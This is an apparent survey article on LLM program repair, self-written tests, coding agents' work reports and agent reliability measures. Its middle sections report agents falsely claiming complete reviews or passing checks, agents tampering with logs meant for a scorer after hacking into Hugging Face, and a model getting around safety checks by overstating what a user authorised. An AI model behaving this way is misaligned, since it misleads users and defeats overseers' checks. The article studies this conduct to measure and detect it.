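In *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Twist and Zhang (2026) gave eight models faulty functions without the original request or any tests. When simply asked to repair the code, the models fixed 42% to 61% of small bugs that people had planted in working programs, but only 2% to 11% of their own failed programs. Having the models first describe the code, with a warning that it contained a bug, raised the best result on planted bugs to 65%, but they still fixed at most 11% of their own failed programs.

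The two sets of programs came from different benchmarks, so the comparison isn't exact. The difference also has a good explanation unrelated to who wrote the code. In a program with one planted bug, the rest of the code shows what the program should do. A model's own code may fail because the model misread the request, and then nothing in the code shows the correct reading.

### Repair with real test results

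In 2023, Xinyun Chen and colleagues introduced Self-Debug, an early method in which a model revised its program after seeing the results of running it. They tried several forms of feedback, including plain error messages, the model's own explanation of the code, and execution traces. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson and colleagues (2023) asked whether the gains justified the extra computation. In their experiments, the model explained why its program had failed, then used the explanation to write a new version.

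GPT-4's explanations of what was wrong with the code were a weak point. When a human programmer wrote the explanations instead, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 could write many of the repairs but often couldn't work out what needed repairing. Weaker models also did better when a stronger model explained their mistakes.

Later models need less help. In Arimbur's experiment, all seven models improved when they received error messages, including Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters. Over five attempts, the gains ranged from 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and from 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Some of the largest gains overstate how well the models debug. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval partly because its written reasoning sometimes interfered with extracting the code from its first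 answer. The share of first failures on HumanEval that a model eventually repaired may be more informative. It was 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.6% for the small Llama model.

In all of these models, the kind of error affected how often they repaired it. Arimbur also counted syntax errors, which break the rules of the language, and found that models repaired about 66% of them. Some were hard to repair because the model had left a function unfinished. Models corrected more of their wrong answers on MBPP (about 63%) than on HumanEval (about 45%), probably because MBPP programs are shorter and have fewer places where the mistake could be.

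Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, used much harder problems. They started with 450 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and kept the 32 that four models had failed most often. They allowed up to ten attempts at each. If the answer was wrong, the model received the input, the expected output and its own program's output. If the program was too slow, the model received only a request to make the algorithm faster. The table shows how often the next attempt passed more tests than the failed one.

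| Problem with the program | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | None occurred | 15 of 17 |
| Crashes | 24 of 29 | 4 of 17 |
| Wrong answer | 192 of 572 | 215 of 612 |
| Too slow | 22 of 118 | 24 of 112 |
| Uses too much memory | 3 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

Zhang and Kothari conclude that syntax errors and crashes are the easiest to fix. The Java crashes are an exception, but ten of the 17 came from GPT-4.1-mini, which fixed none of them. The counts also need caution because an attempt that passed one more test than the last counted as a fix, even if the program still failed. A problem that a model failed ten times appears in the table many times, which pulls the percentages down toward those of the hardest problems.

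Two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were reasoning models. After a wrong answer, their next attempt was better 56% of the time, compared with 27% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. The reasoning models also kept solving new problems in later rounds, while the other two mostly stopped improving after one or two. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them.

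On a problem about finding the minimum cost of making all the numbers in a list equal, o4-mini's first program checked too few candidate values and returned 122 instead of 118. After seeing this error, the model added some candidates, failed on another input, and added more. Its third program passed every test. The feedback clearly helped, but the model may have kept adding candidates until the tests passed rather than worked out which values were sufficient.

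DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs for a problem about paths through a network, and all ten were too slow, although the first already passed 99.56% of the tests. The feedback made clear that speed was the problem but gave no hint of the different algorithm the model needed.

### Why the gains fade

Most successful repairs come early. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first retry produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes the usual pattern as exponential decay, in which each attempt adds a roughly constant fraction of what the previous one added.

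One reason is that the easy cases get fixed, leaving the harder ones. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a failed program was 36 times more likely to be fixed if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. So feedback mostly helped with tasks the model could sometimes solve without it, and did little for those where every first attempt had failed.

About 38% of the programs that models never fixed stayed the same through all ten attempts. This rose to about 49% when the models could see the full history of their attempts. Seeing the history didn't raise the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on the hardest benchmark. This is probably because earlier wrong versions in the prompt make models more likely to write similar code.

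More reasoning doesn't always help a model that is stuck. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that models guiding their own repairs fixed most of the problems they would ever fix in the first two passes, then kept returning to the same places in the code. More reasoning did not improve the repairs, and for most models it made them worse. The longer reasoning often used up the token limit before the model had written any code, which may explain the apparent conflict with Zhang and Kothari. A reasoning model has a better chance when it has enough tokens and gets a new failed test each round.

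Repair becomes less effective so quickly that starting over might work just as well. Arimbur compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent attempts on HumanEval. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems by repair and 90.9% by fresh attempts, and repair used less than half as many tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, fresh attempts did slightly better (79.9% against 76.8%). These differences are four or five problems out of 164. The two methods also used different amounts of randomness in choosing tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much the error messages helped.

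Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran a broader comparison in which every method had the same number of model calls. In most comparisons, generating several programs and keeping the best one did at least as well as having a model refine its own code or respond to a reviewer agent. Most of Kadam's measures concerned qualities such as complexity and security, so the results provide little evidence about fixing wrong answers. But they do show that a repair loop should be compared with fresh attempts using the same number of model calls. Zhang and Kothari didn't make that comparison, so some of their models' later successes may have come from having ten tries.

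### Exact feedback without the right revision

Even complete and correct feedback doesn't guarantee a correct revision. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with written text instead of code in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They asked 19 models for passages that met strict conditions, such as an exact number of words or a particular word at a given position. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove. Each model could revise up to eight times.

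GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, so the best models of 2026 could use such feedback almost perfectly. Twelve smaller models that the researchers ran themselves succeeded in only 39.3% of cases on average. Some larger commercial models also failed often. Qwen3.7 Plus, for example, reached the exact word count in 43.0% of cases, although the feedback always included the size of the error.

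Jiang and colleagues had several small models revise the same drafts, and Llama 3.1 8B succeeded between 42.5 and 77.1 percentage points more often than the others, so the starting drafts did not cause the difference. They also varied the requested change while keeping the draft fixed, and found that each model responded in its own pattern. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged for any request between removing 10 words and adding 20.

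As with code, models that failed often repeated themselves, returning a draft identical to an earlier one in 84.8% of the unsuccessful runs on exact-length tasks. When the researchers removed the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt after a repeat, two models became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to write something new, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

The results may not carry over directly to programs. Word counts are an awkward target for a system that works in tokens, and feedback that a passage is 12 words too long fully describes the problem. A failed test shows only a symptom, so after seeing "expected 3, got 5" for `second_largest`, the model still has to work out that the duplicates caused the error.

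Telling a model where its attempt went wrong can help more than giving it only the error. In *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026), models wrote programs that print a plan for solving a puzzle. On puzzles designed to test recovery, models given only the error recovered in fewer than 3.1% of cases. When they were also told how far the plan had worked, a GPT model recovered in at least 30% of cases and a Gemini model in over 70%. However, a faulty puzzle plan has an obvious first invalid move, while a program with a logical fault may run to the end without an obvious point of failure.

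### When a model writes its own tests

A model that writes its own tests could in principle produce unlimited feedback, but the tests may be based on the same misreading of the request as the program, as in the earlier case of the overlooked word "distinct".

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models define the full set of acceptable answers to a task. For some tasks, the model listed the answers, such as all the words with a double letter among 15 given words. For programming tasks, the model wrote a test suite, and the set was every program that would pass it. The models wrote each list or suite in one go, without reasoning first.

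The models were fairly good at judging individual programs, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. But the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, mainly because the models invented requirements. For example, a suite for `second_largest` might demand an empty result for a list with one number, although the request doesn't mention that case.

Most of the problems were in the tests' expected outputs. When Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong ones with the outputs of a program known to be correct, the number of usable suites rose by a factor of 3.3 to 10.6, and those suites still caught 94% of wrong programs. The models had evidently chosen useful inputs but made mistakes in working out the correct outputs.

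Bansal and colleagues found the opposite: models had difficulty with the inputs, but their outputs were nearly always right. Differences between the two tasks explain much of the disagreement. In VIBEPASS, the models wrote one test aimed at a subtle fault in a program that had already passed some official tests. Chen and colleagues needed whole suites for easier problems, and one wrong expected output is enough to make a suite reject correct programs. If a model gets each expected output right 90% of the time, all the outputs in a suite of ten independent tests will be right only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

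Reasoning before answering almost eliminated the gap between GPT-5.1's judging and its listing on tasks with a simple rule, such as the double letters. On test suites, it narrowed the gap for a Claude Opus model but didn't help GPT-5.1. A more dependable remedy is to discard any suite that rejects a program known to be correct. This reduced the share of correct programs wrongly rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the suites. This method also requires a correct program, which someone asking a model to write one doesn't have.

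An invented requirement causes a visible failure that a person can investigate, but a misreading that affects both the program and its tests does not. Chen and colleagues compared the models' tests with programs known to be right or wrong, so their figures measure how often the tests were faulty, not how often a model made the same mistake in its own code. In an experiment that Arimbur cites, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved little or did worse on HumanEval when it debugged with tests it had written itself.

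A repair can also pass tests written by people without fixing the underlying problem. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) gives the example of a program that failed to copy empty data series. The developer changed how copying works, so that the copy gets its own data. The model only added a special case for empty series. Its version passed all the developers' tests but still didn't copy series as they intended.

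### What changes when an agent can run the code

Most of these experiments use short functions with a complete description, and the model gets at most one round of results per attempt. An agent has many more options, such as running a program thousands of times, printing intermediate values, or writing a second, simpler version and comparing the two.

For `second_largest`, an agent could compare `sorted(xs)[-2]` with a slow version that finds the largest number, removes every copy of it and searches again. On random lists of three digits, the two disagree whenever the largest digit appears exactly twice, which happens 13.5% of the time. Fifty random lists would have about a 99.9% chance of exposing the fault. The agent wouldn't have to guess in advance that duplicates were the problem, and making that kind of guess was the hardest step for models in VIBEPASS. But if the agent misread the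 request and wrote a slow version that removed only one copy of the largest number, the two versions would agree on every list.

Agents with tools still have trouble finding bugs that nobody has reported. In *Active-SWE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents real projects and the names of the files that developers had changed to fix a known bug. All the agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and could search the project, edit it and run tests. In one version of the task, they received the original bug report. In the other, they were told only to find and fix bugs in those files. With the report, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 59% of the bugs and GLM-5.2 fixed 58%. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 26% and GLM-5.2 fixed 17%.

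These agents could evidently make many of the repairs once they had a description of the problem. But the report often also explains what the developers want the code to do, and without that an agent may not be able to tell a bug from a deliberate choice. Part of the drop may therefore come from missing requirements rather than poor detection.

The score also counts only the bug that the developers recorded. The agents often found other apparent bugs, and Li and colleagues asked them to write tests that failed on the original code and passed after the repair. In 75% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote such a test for every bug it reported, according to a language model that matched tests to bugs. Some of these bugs were probably real, but such a test can also enforce a requirement that the agent invented, as in the suites that Chen and colleagues studied.

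*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) shows how much a description of the fault can help a model write tests. A model that had seen the bug description and the repair wrote tests that detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests detected five. The existing tests weren't aimed at these bugs, so the result doesn't show that the model was a better tester than the developers. The model's tests were useful for checking that a known bug hadn't returned.

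The amount of code also matters. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of detection, repair and testing helped more clearly with single files than with whole projects. Li and colleagues tried GLM-5.2 on two established projects, each with ten recorded bugs. The agent fixed none when it reviewed a whole project at once. When it reviewed a few files at a time until it had covered the whole project, it fixed two bugs in one project and one in the other.

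## What agents report about their work, and what the records show

An agent that works for an hour may run hundreds of commands, and few users read them all. Most decide whether to accept the work by reading the work report, which is the agent's own account of what it did, checked and achieved. An agent that continues the project later may have little other information about the earlier work.

### Comparing a report with the log

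The program that runs an agent normally logs every file the agent opens, every command it runs and every result that comes back. Researchers can check whether an agent's report is accurate by comparing its claims with this log, even if they don't know whether the work is good.

Suppose an agent fixes `second_largest` by adding `set`, runs nothing, and reports that all tests pass. Its report is false even though the code is correct. If another agent leaves the faulty line in place but accurately reports that it tried only [1, 2, 3], the user at least knows that the agent didn't test a list with duplicates.

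### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used this method to build OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. In one task, an agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and in another it vets a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three are code reviews, such as deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The prompts ask the agent to describe how it scoped its review. Each model can take in all of a task's files at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room.

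Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. In 67.9% of the remaining 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file.

The benchmark counts a file as opened if at least one line found nowhere else in the task's files appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. A keyword search that returns a single such line therefore counts, though seeing only the file's name doesn't. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file by this lenient rule, it read less than half of the lines. The benchmark doesn't penalise the agent in these runs for claiming a complete review.

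Skipping files may be a sensible way to review a project if the search is targeted and the user learns that files were skipped. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each final report with the list of opened files and sorted the incomplete reviews into those whose reports disclosed the gap, those whose reports didn't mention it, and those whose reports falsely described the review as complete. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. The table shows seven of the models, each with 100 runs, and the total for all twelve.

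| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 75.6% |
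| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85.1% |
| All twelve | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

Grok 4.6 left the gap unmentioned in more than half of its runs, and its misleading share is almost the same as Claude Fable 5's. Counting only false claims would make it look by far the most honest model. A false claim is easier to prove because it directly conflicts with the log, but an omission may mislead a user just as much if the user asked how the agent had scoped its review.

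The researchers also planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The false claim itself doesn't cause the misses, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but they told their users that the review was incomplete. These figures pool tasks whose defects differ in difficulty, so the exact ratios depend partly on which tasks produced which kind of report.

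In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that each take on part of the work. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. A main agent sees mostly what its subagents send back, so it may pass on a claim without any direct way of knowing that it is false. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can relay such claims without checking them.

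The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

The rate was much lower on a different kind of task in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents and could try them out on a few sample cases before delivering them. In nine of 61 final reports, the coding agents claimed completions that their own records contradicted. The records contradicted none of the reports in which they admitted partial failure. But most of the delivered agents worked poorly, and some misreported their own results. One was supposed to produce five categories of output, but it left four empty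 in every test and declared its run complete.

### Claims in real development sessions

Benchmarks can't measure how often developers receive false reports in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for them in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They sampled 435 work reports and compared the claims in each with the session log up to that point. They called a claim unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log established, so some unfaithful claims may be true. They didn't call a claim unfaithful merely because the log contained no test of it.

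Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of these contained more than one. The rate may differ in companies' private projects, because all the sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs.

Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In the largest group, 110 claims, the agent declared something complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the program didn't work under a condition that the agent had said it handled. This way of collecting claims may exaggerate the share of overstated success, because users probably notice a feature that still fails more readily than a wrong count in a summary.

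In one case, a server kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that they would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user reported this, and found that the routine discarded any block of database instructions that began with a comment. Every block began with one, so the routine had created no tables.

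The agent had made the change it described, but it treated the new calls as proof that the tables would exist and didn't check what the calls did. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims in which an agent similarly presented a real edit or a limited check as proof of a further result. In one, a plugin passed a 19-millisecond test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that the real program would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

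An agent can also base its report on a real check of the wrong thing. One agent sent a fix to a production system and reported that the system was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running, so a user would not have discovered the error by asking whether the check had passed.

Correcting these problems took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures cover only the problems that somebody noticed. Unnoticed ones may cause trouble later, when a developer builds on work that doesn't exist.

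### How often the log was enough to catch the error

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It receives each report and the log up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It is instructed to identify each claim and compare it with the log, using guidance based on the kinds of error found earlier. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

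The comparison covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply that 484 of them were unfaithful. FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims (about 421), and 90.9% of its alarms were correct, with about 42 false alarms. The simple request found 59.7% (about 289), and 78.7% of its alarms were correct, with about 78 false alarms.

The log therefore usually contained enough to expose the error before the agent reported on its work. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy, but the simple request did not.

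This evidence is limited because people labelled the claims by reading the same logs, and the comparison left out claims that the logs couldn't confirm or refute. The detector's score measures how well it reproduces those people's verdicts, so it can't show how many false claims leave no evidence in the logs.

### Contrary evidence that agents didn't use

An agent may also go wrong long before it writes its report and continue despite signs of trouble. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced how this happened in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure and looked for anything in the log that contradicted it.

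Contrary evidence appeared before the failure in 68 runs (72%). In 60 of those (88%), no agent that had the evidence acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For example, one agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

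The first fault typically came early, about 18% of the way through a run. Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. For instance, one system could detect when its agents were stuck in a loop, and it made a new plan. That plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

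These results are weaker evidence about current coding agents than those of the other two studies. Nearly all the runs came from two older systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, working mostly on questions that required research. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and no people annotated the same runs independently. In 88 runs, the researchers could compare the step where Claude placed the original fault with a human label for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs, although the labels measure slightly different things.

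The sample also contains only failures. It excludes runs in which an agent noticed contrary evidence, changed course and succeeded, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general. An error can look obvious to an annotator who already knows that the run failed. In about half of the Magentic-One runs, a content filter stopped the system and the surrounding program printed a final answer that no agent had written. The filter may have stopped some agents before they could use the evidence.

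### Competing explanations

An agent might make a false claim because it has lost track of what happened. A log can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a model may fail to use a detail in the middle of it. This fits the 41 runs in which no agent mentioned the contrary evidence, but not the 19 in which one did. It also explains only part of the OverclaimBench results. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents were just forgetting a few files, false claims should be concentrated in reviews that were nearly complete.

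Another possibility is that an agent commits early to a theory of the problem and interprets later results to fit it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this tunnel vision in *DistDebug-Bench*. They gave agents 120 real bugs from distributed systems, in which many computers work together, and asked them to find the code responsible. One bug report emphasised a part of the program called quorum. The cause was in the folder above quorum's, but agents often searched only quorum's folder and reached a coherent but wrong diagnosis.

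Their statistic for tunnel vision is less convincing than this example. In only 21.0% of 124 runs did the agent's final diagnosis fall outside the first two source files it had inspected. But an agent that starts in the right place has no reason to look elsewhere. The diagnosis fell outside those files in 11% of the 80 successful runs, compared with 39% of the 44 unsuccessful ones. The agents that failed had moved on more often, probably because their bugs were harder to locate. Early commitment also can't easily explain why an agent claims to have read a file, because that claim doesn't depend on any theory about the bug.

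Training that rewards apparent success would explain such claims better. If a grader reads only the final report, claiming a review that never happened scores as well as doing one, and admitting a gap may score worse. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The grader may be unable to tell false claims from true ones, or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. In the second case, training never taught them to distinguish finishing a task from saying that they had, and the problem would appear only later, on long and tedious tasks.

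Some evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The reward-seeking experiment with versions of o3 also supports it. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, yet the GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This training may have failed to carry over because the OverclaimBench tasks are feasible, and an agent that stops early hasn't run into an obvious failure to admit. But Smyth and colleagues didn't train any models, so they can't show that rewards caused the false reports.

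Three experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- Give the agent an accurate list of the files it opened just before it writes its report. If false claims become rare, the agent had probably lost track of its work.
- Give a new session of the same model the log's evidence without the earlier agent's theory, and ask it to continue the task. If the new session changes course much more often, the theory was getting in the way.
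- Train copies of one model on the same tasks, with a grader that sees only the report for some copies and the full log for others. If the first group makes more false claims on new tasks, the reward is at least partly responsible.

These explanations can also be true at the same time. An agent might commit to a wrong repair early, fail to check it, and then describe it with the confidence that its training rewarded.

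FaithDetector's comparison resembles the second experiment, since a model that hadn't done the work found 59.7% of the unfaithful claims after a single question. However, that model was also looking for errors, and it was often a different model from the one that wrote the report.

### Why a false report isn't proof of deception

An agent deceives somebody only if it internally represents a claim as false and makes the claim to create a false belief. A mismatch between the agent's report and the log doesn't establish either condition. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition of a false claim.

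Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, give an example in which a mistake is the simpler explanation. An agent in a simulated office had to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark. After writing to Mike, it tried to open the chat with Mark, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent carried on as if it had switched and sent Mark's information to Mike. If it had then reported contacting Mark, the log would have contradicted the report, but nothing in the case suggests that the agent wanted to mislead anybody.

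A model may also write that it reviewed every file because reviews in its training data usually contain such a sentence. Similarly, when asked about a sum, Claude described the addition method taught in school, although it had computed the sum differently.

Better evidence of intent would be written reasoning in which an agent notes that files remain unread and then decides to claim otherwise, or false claims that become rarer when the agent believes somebody will check the log. Smyth and colleagues cite a recent incident that comes closer to such evidence. METR investigated OpenAI agents that had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. It found that the agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs and tried out ways of tampering with those logs. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear signs of faked tool calls. A log is therefore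 reliable evidence about an agent only if the agent can't write to it.

### What developers publish about their own models

Developers now check their own models for false reports and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

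Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, describes it as less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to say something it knows to be false when the harm seems low. In internal use, Anthropic found that the model had, in rare cases, got around safety checks or faulty permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

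OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The flags cover more than false reports, so the share of false reports may have changed by a different amount. OpenAI also warns that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

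Low rates of dishonest reporting in one test don't necessarily carry over to another. Digital Applied (2026) quotes an Anthropic figure of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code by Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of its runs. The two tests measure different things, and Anthropic's result may well reflect real progress on the kind of summary it tested.

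A sudden improvement can be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems, as agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. The AI publication Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate that incident, told readers not to take much comfort from specific kinds of misbehaviour falling from a high rate to almost none between two models. Training aimed closely at the tested behaviour could produce such a drop while leaving related behaviour, such as claiming to have read an unopened file, largely unchanged.

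## Measuring reliability and deciding where to trust the output

An agent's report on its own work may be false, so users often go by its track record, usually its average accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this average leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they measure four other properties. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail, and safety is how much harm its failures cause.

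### Two agents with the same average

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues have an agent attempt every task several times. If it succeeds on a task in a share $p$ of the attempts, the task's score is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores.

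Suppose two agents each succeed 75% of the time. One always solves the same three quarters of the tasks, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 75% chance of solving each task, so its consistency is $(2 \times 0.75 - 1)^2 = 0.25$. On a task picked at random, the consistent agent has a 75% chance of succeeding four times in a row, while the inconsistent one has a $0.75^4$ chance, or about 32%.

The consistent agent is the better choice for a job that runs unattended every night, once its user has learned which jobs it can do. But the inconsistent agent is better if the user has a perfect test for correct output, because four attempts will include at least one success 99.6% of the time, while retrying doesn't help with tasks the consistent agent always fails. Low consistency is therefore mainly a problem for users who can't tell good attempts from bad ones.

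Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model as an agent five times on each of 165 research and file-handling tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low even for the newest models, although the researchers had turned off random sampling where they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

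The true consistency is probably even lower, because with only five runs, chance makes some success rates look more extreme than they are. An agent with a 75% chance of succeeding on every task would score about 0.40 on average instead of its true consistency of 0.25.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Rewording the instructions, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", lowered robustness more, though the amount varied between models. The same weakness appeared when researchers changed the wording of familiar problems.

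Safety is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. An agent that leaked customer data in one run out of 100 would still score 0.99, so Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and leave it out of their overall score. The overall score, which averages the other three measures, rose only slightly over the 24 months, and it rose more on τ-bench than on GAIA. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so agents may have improved more on other kinds of work.

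### Confidence and abstention

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort the $N$ tasks into groups by confidence. If group $b$ has $n_b$ tasks, an average confidence of $\bar c_b$ and a success rate of $\bar y_b$, the calibration score is

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|$$

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence has a perfect calibration score of 1, but its confidence doesn't indicate which results are wrong. Suppose another agent with the same success rate states 95% confidence when it succeeds and 85% when it fails. Its calibration score is only 0.75, yet a user who rechecked every result with confidence below 90% would find every failure. Researchers call the ability to separate successes from failures "discrimination" and measure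 it by AUROC, which is 0.5 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

Rabanser and colleagues base their overall predictability score on the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. The two agents would get nearly the same predictability score, about 0.81 for one and 0.82 for the other, even though one agent's confidence is useless for separating successes from failures and the other's separates them perfectly.

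Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. A recent agent's average confidence is therefore more believable than it used to be, but its individual ratings may not show which results to recheck. Errors in a benchmark can also distort these figures. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Agents looked better calibrated once the researchers left those tasks out, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

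An agent that can recognise its likely failures can also abstain. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts it as reliable behaviour when an agent stops or asks for human review because its reasoning lacks support. If a wrong answer costs $L$ and passing the task to a person costs $h$, an agent with a probability $q$ of being right should answer only if $(1-q)L < h$. If a wrong answer costs $2,000 and a handover costs $100, the agent should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. If a wrong answer costs $200, it needs to be only more than 50% sure. Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining encourage it to answer in both cases.

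### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

An agent's average accuracy also depends on how long the tasks are. METR's time horizons take this into account by fitting a curve to an agent's results. If $t$ is the time that a task takes a human expert, the estimated chance of success is

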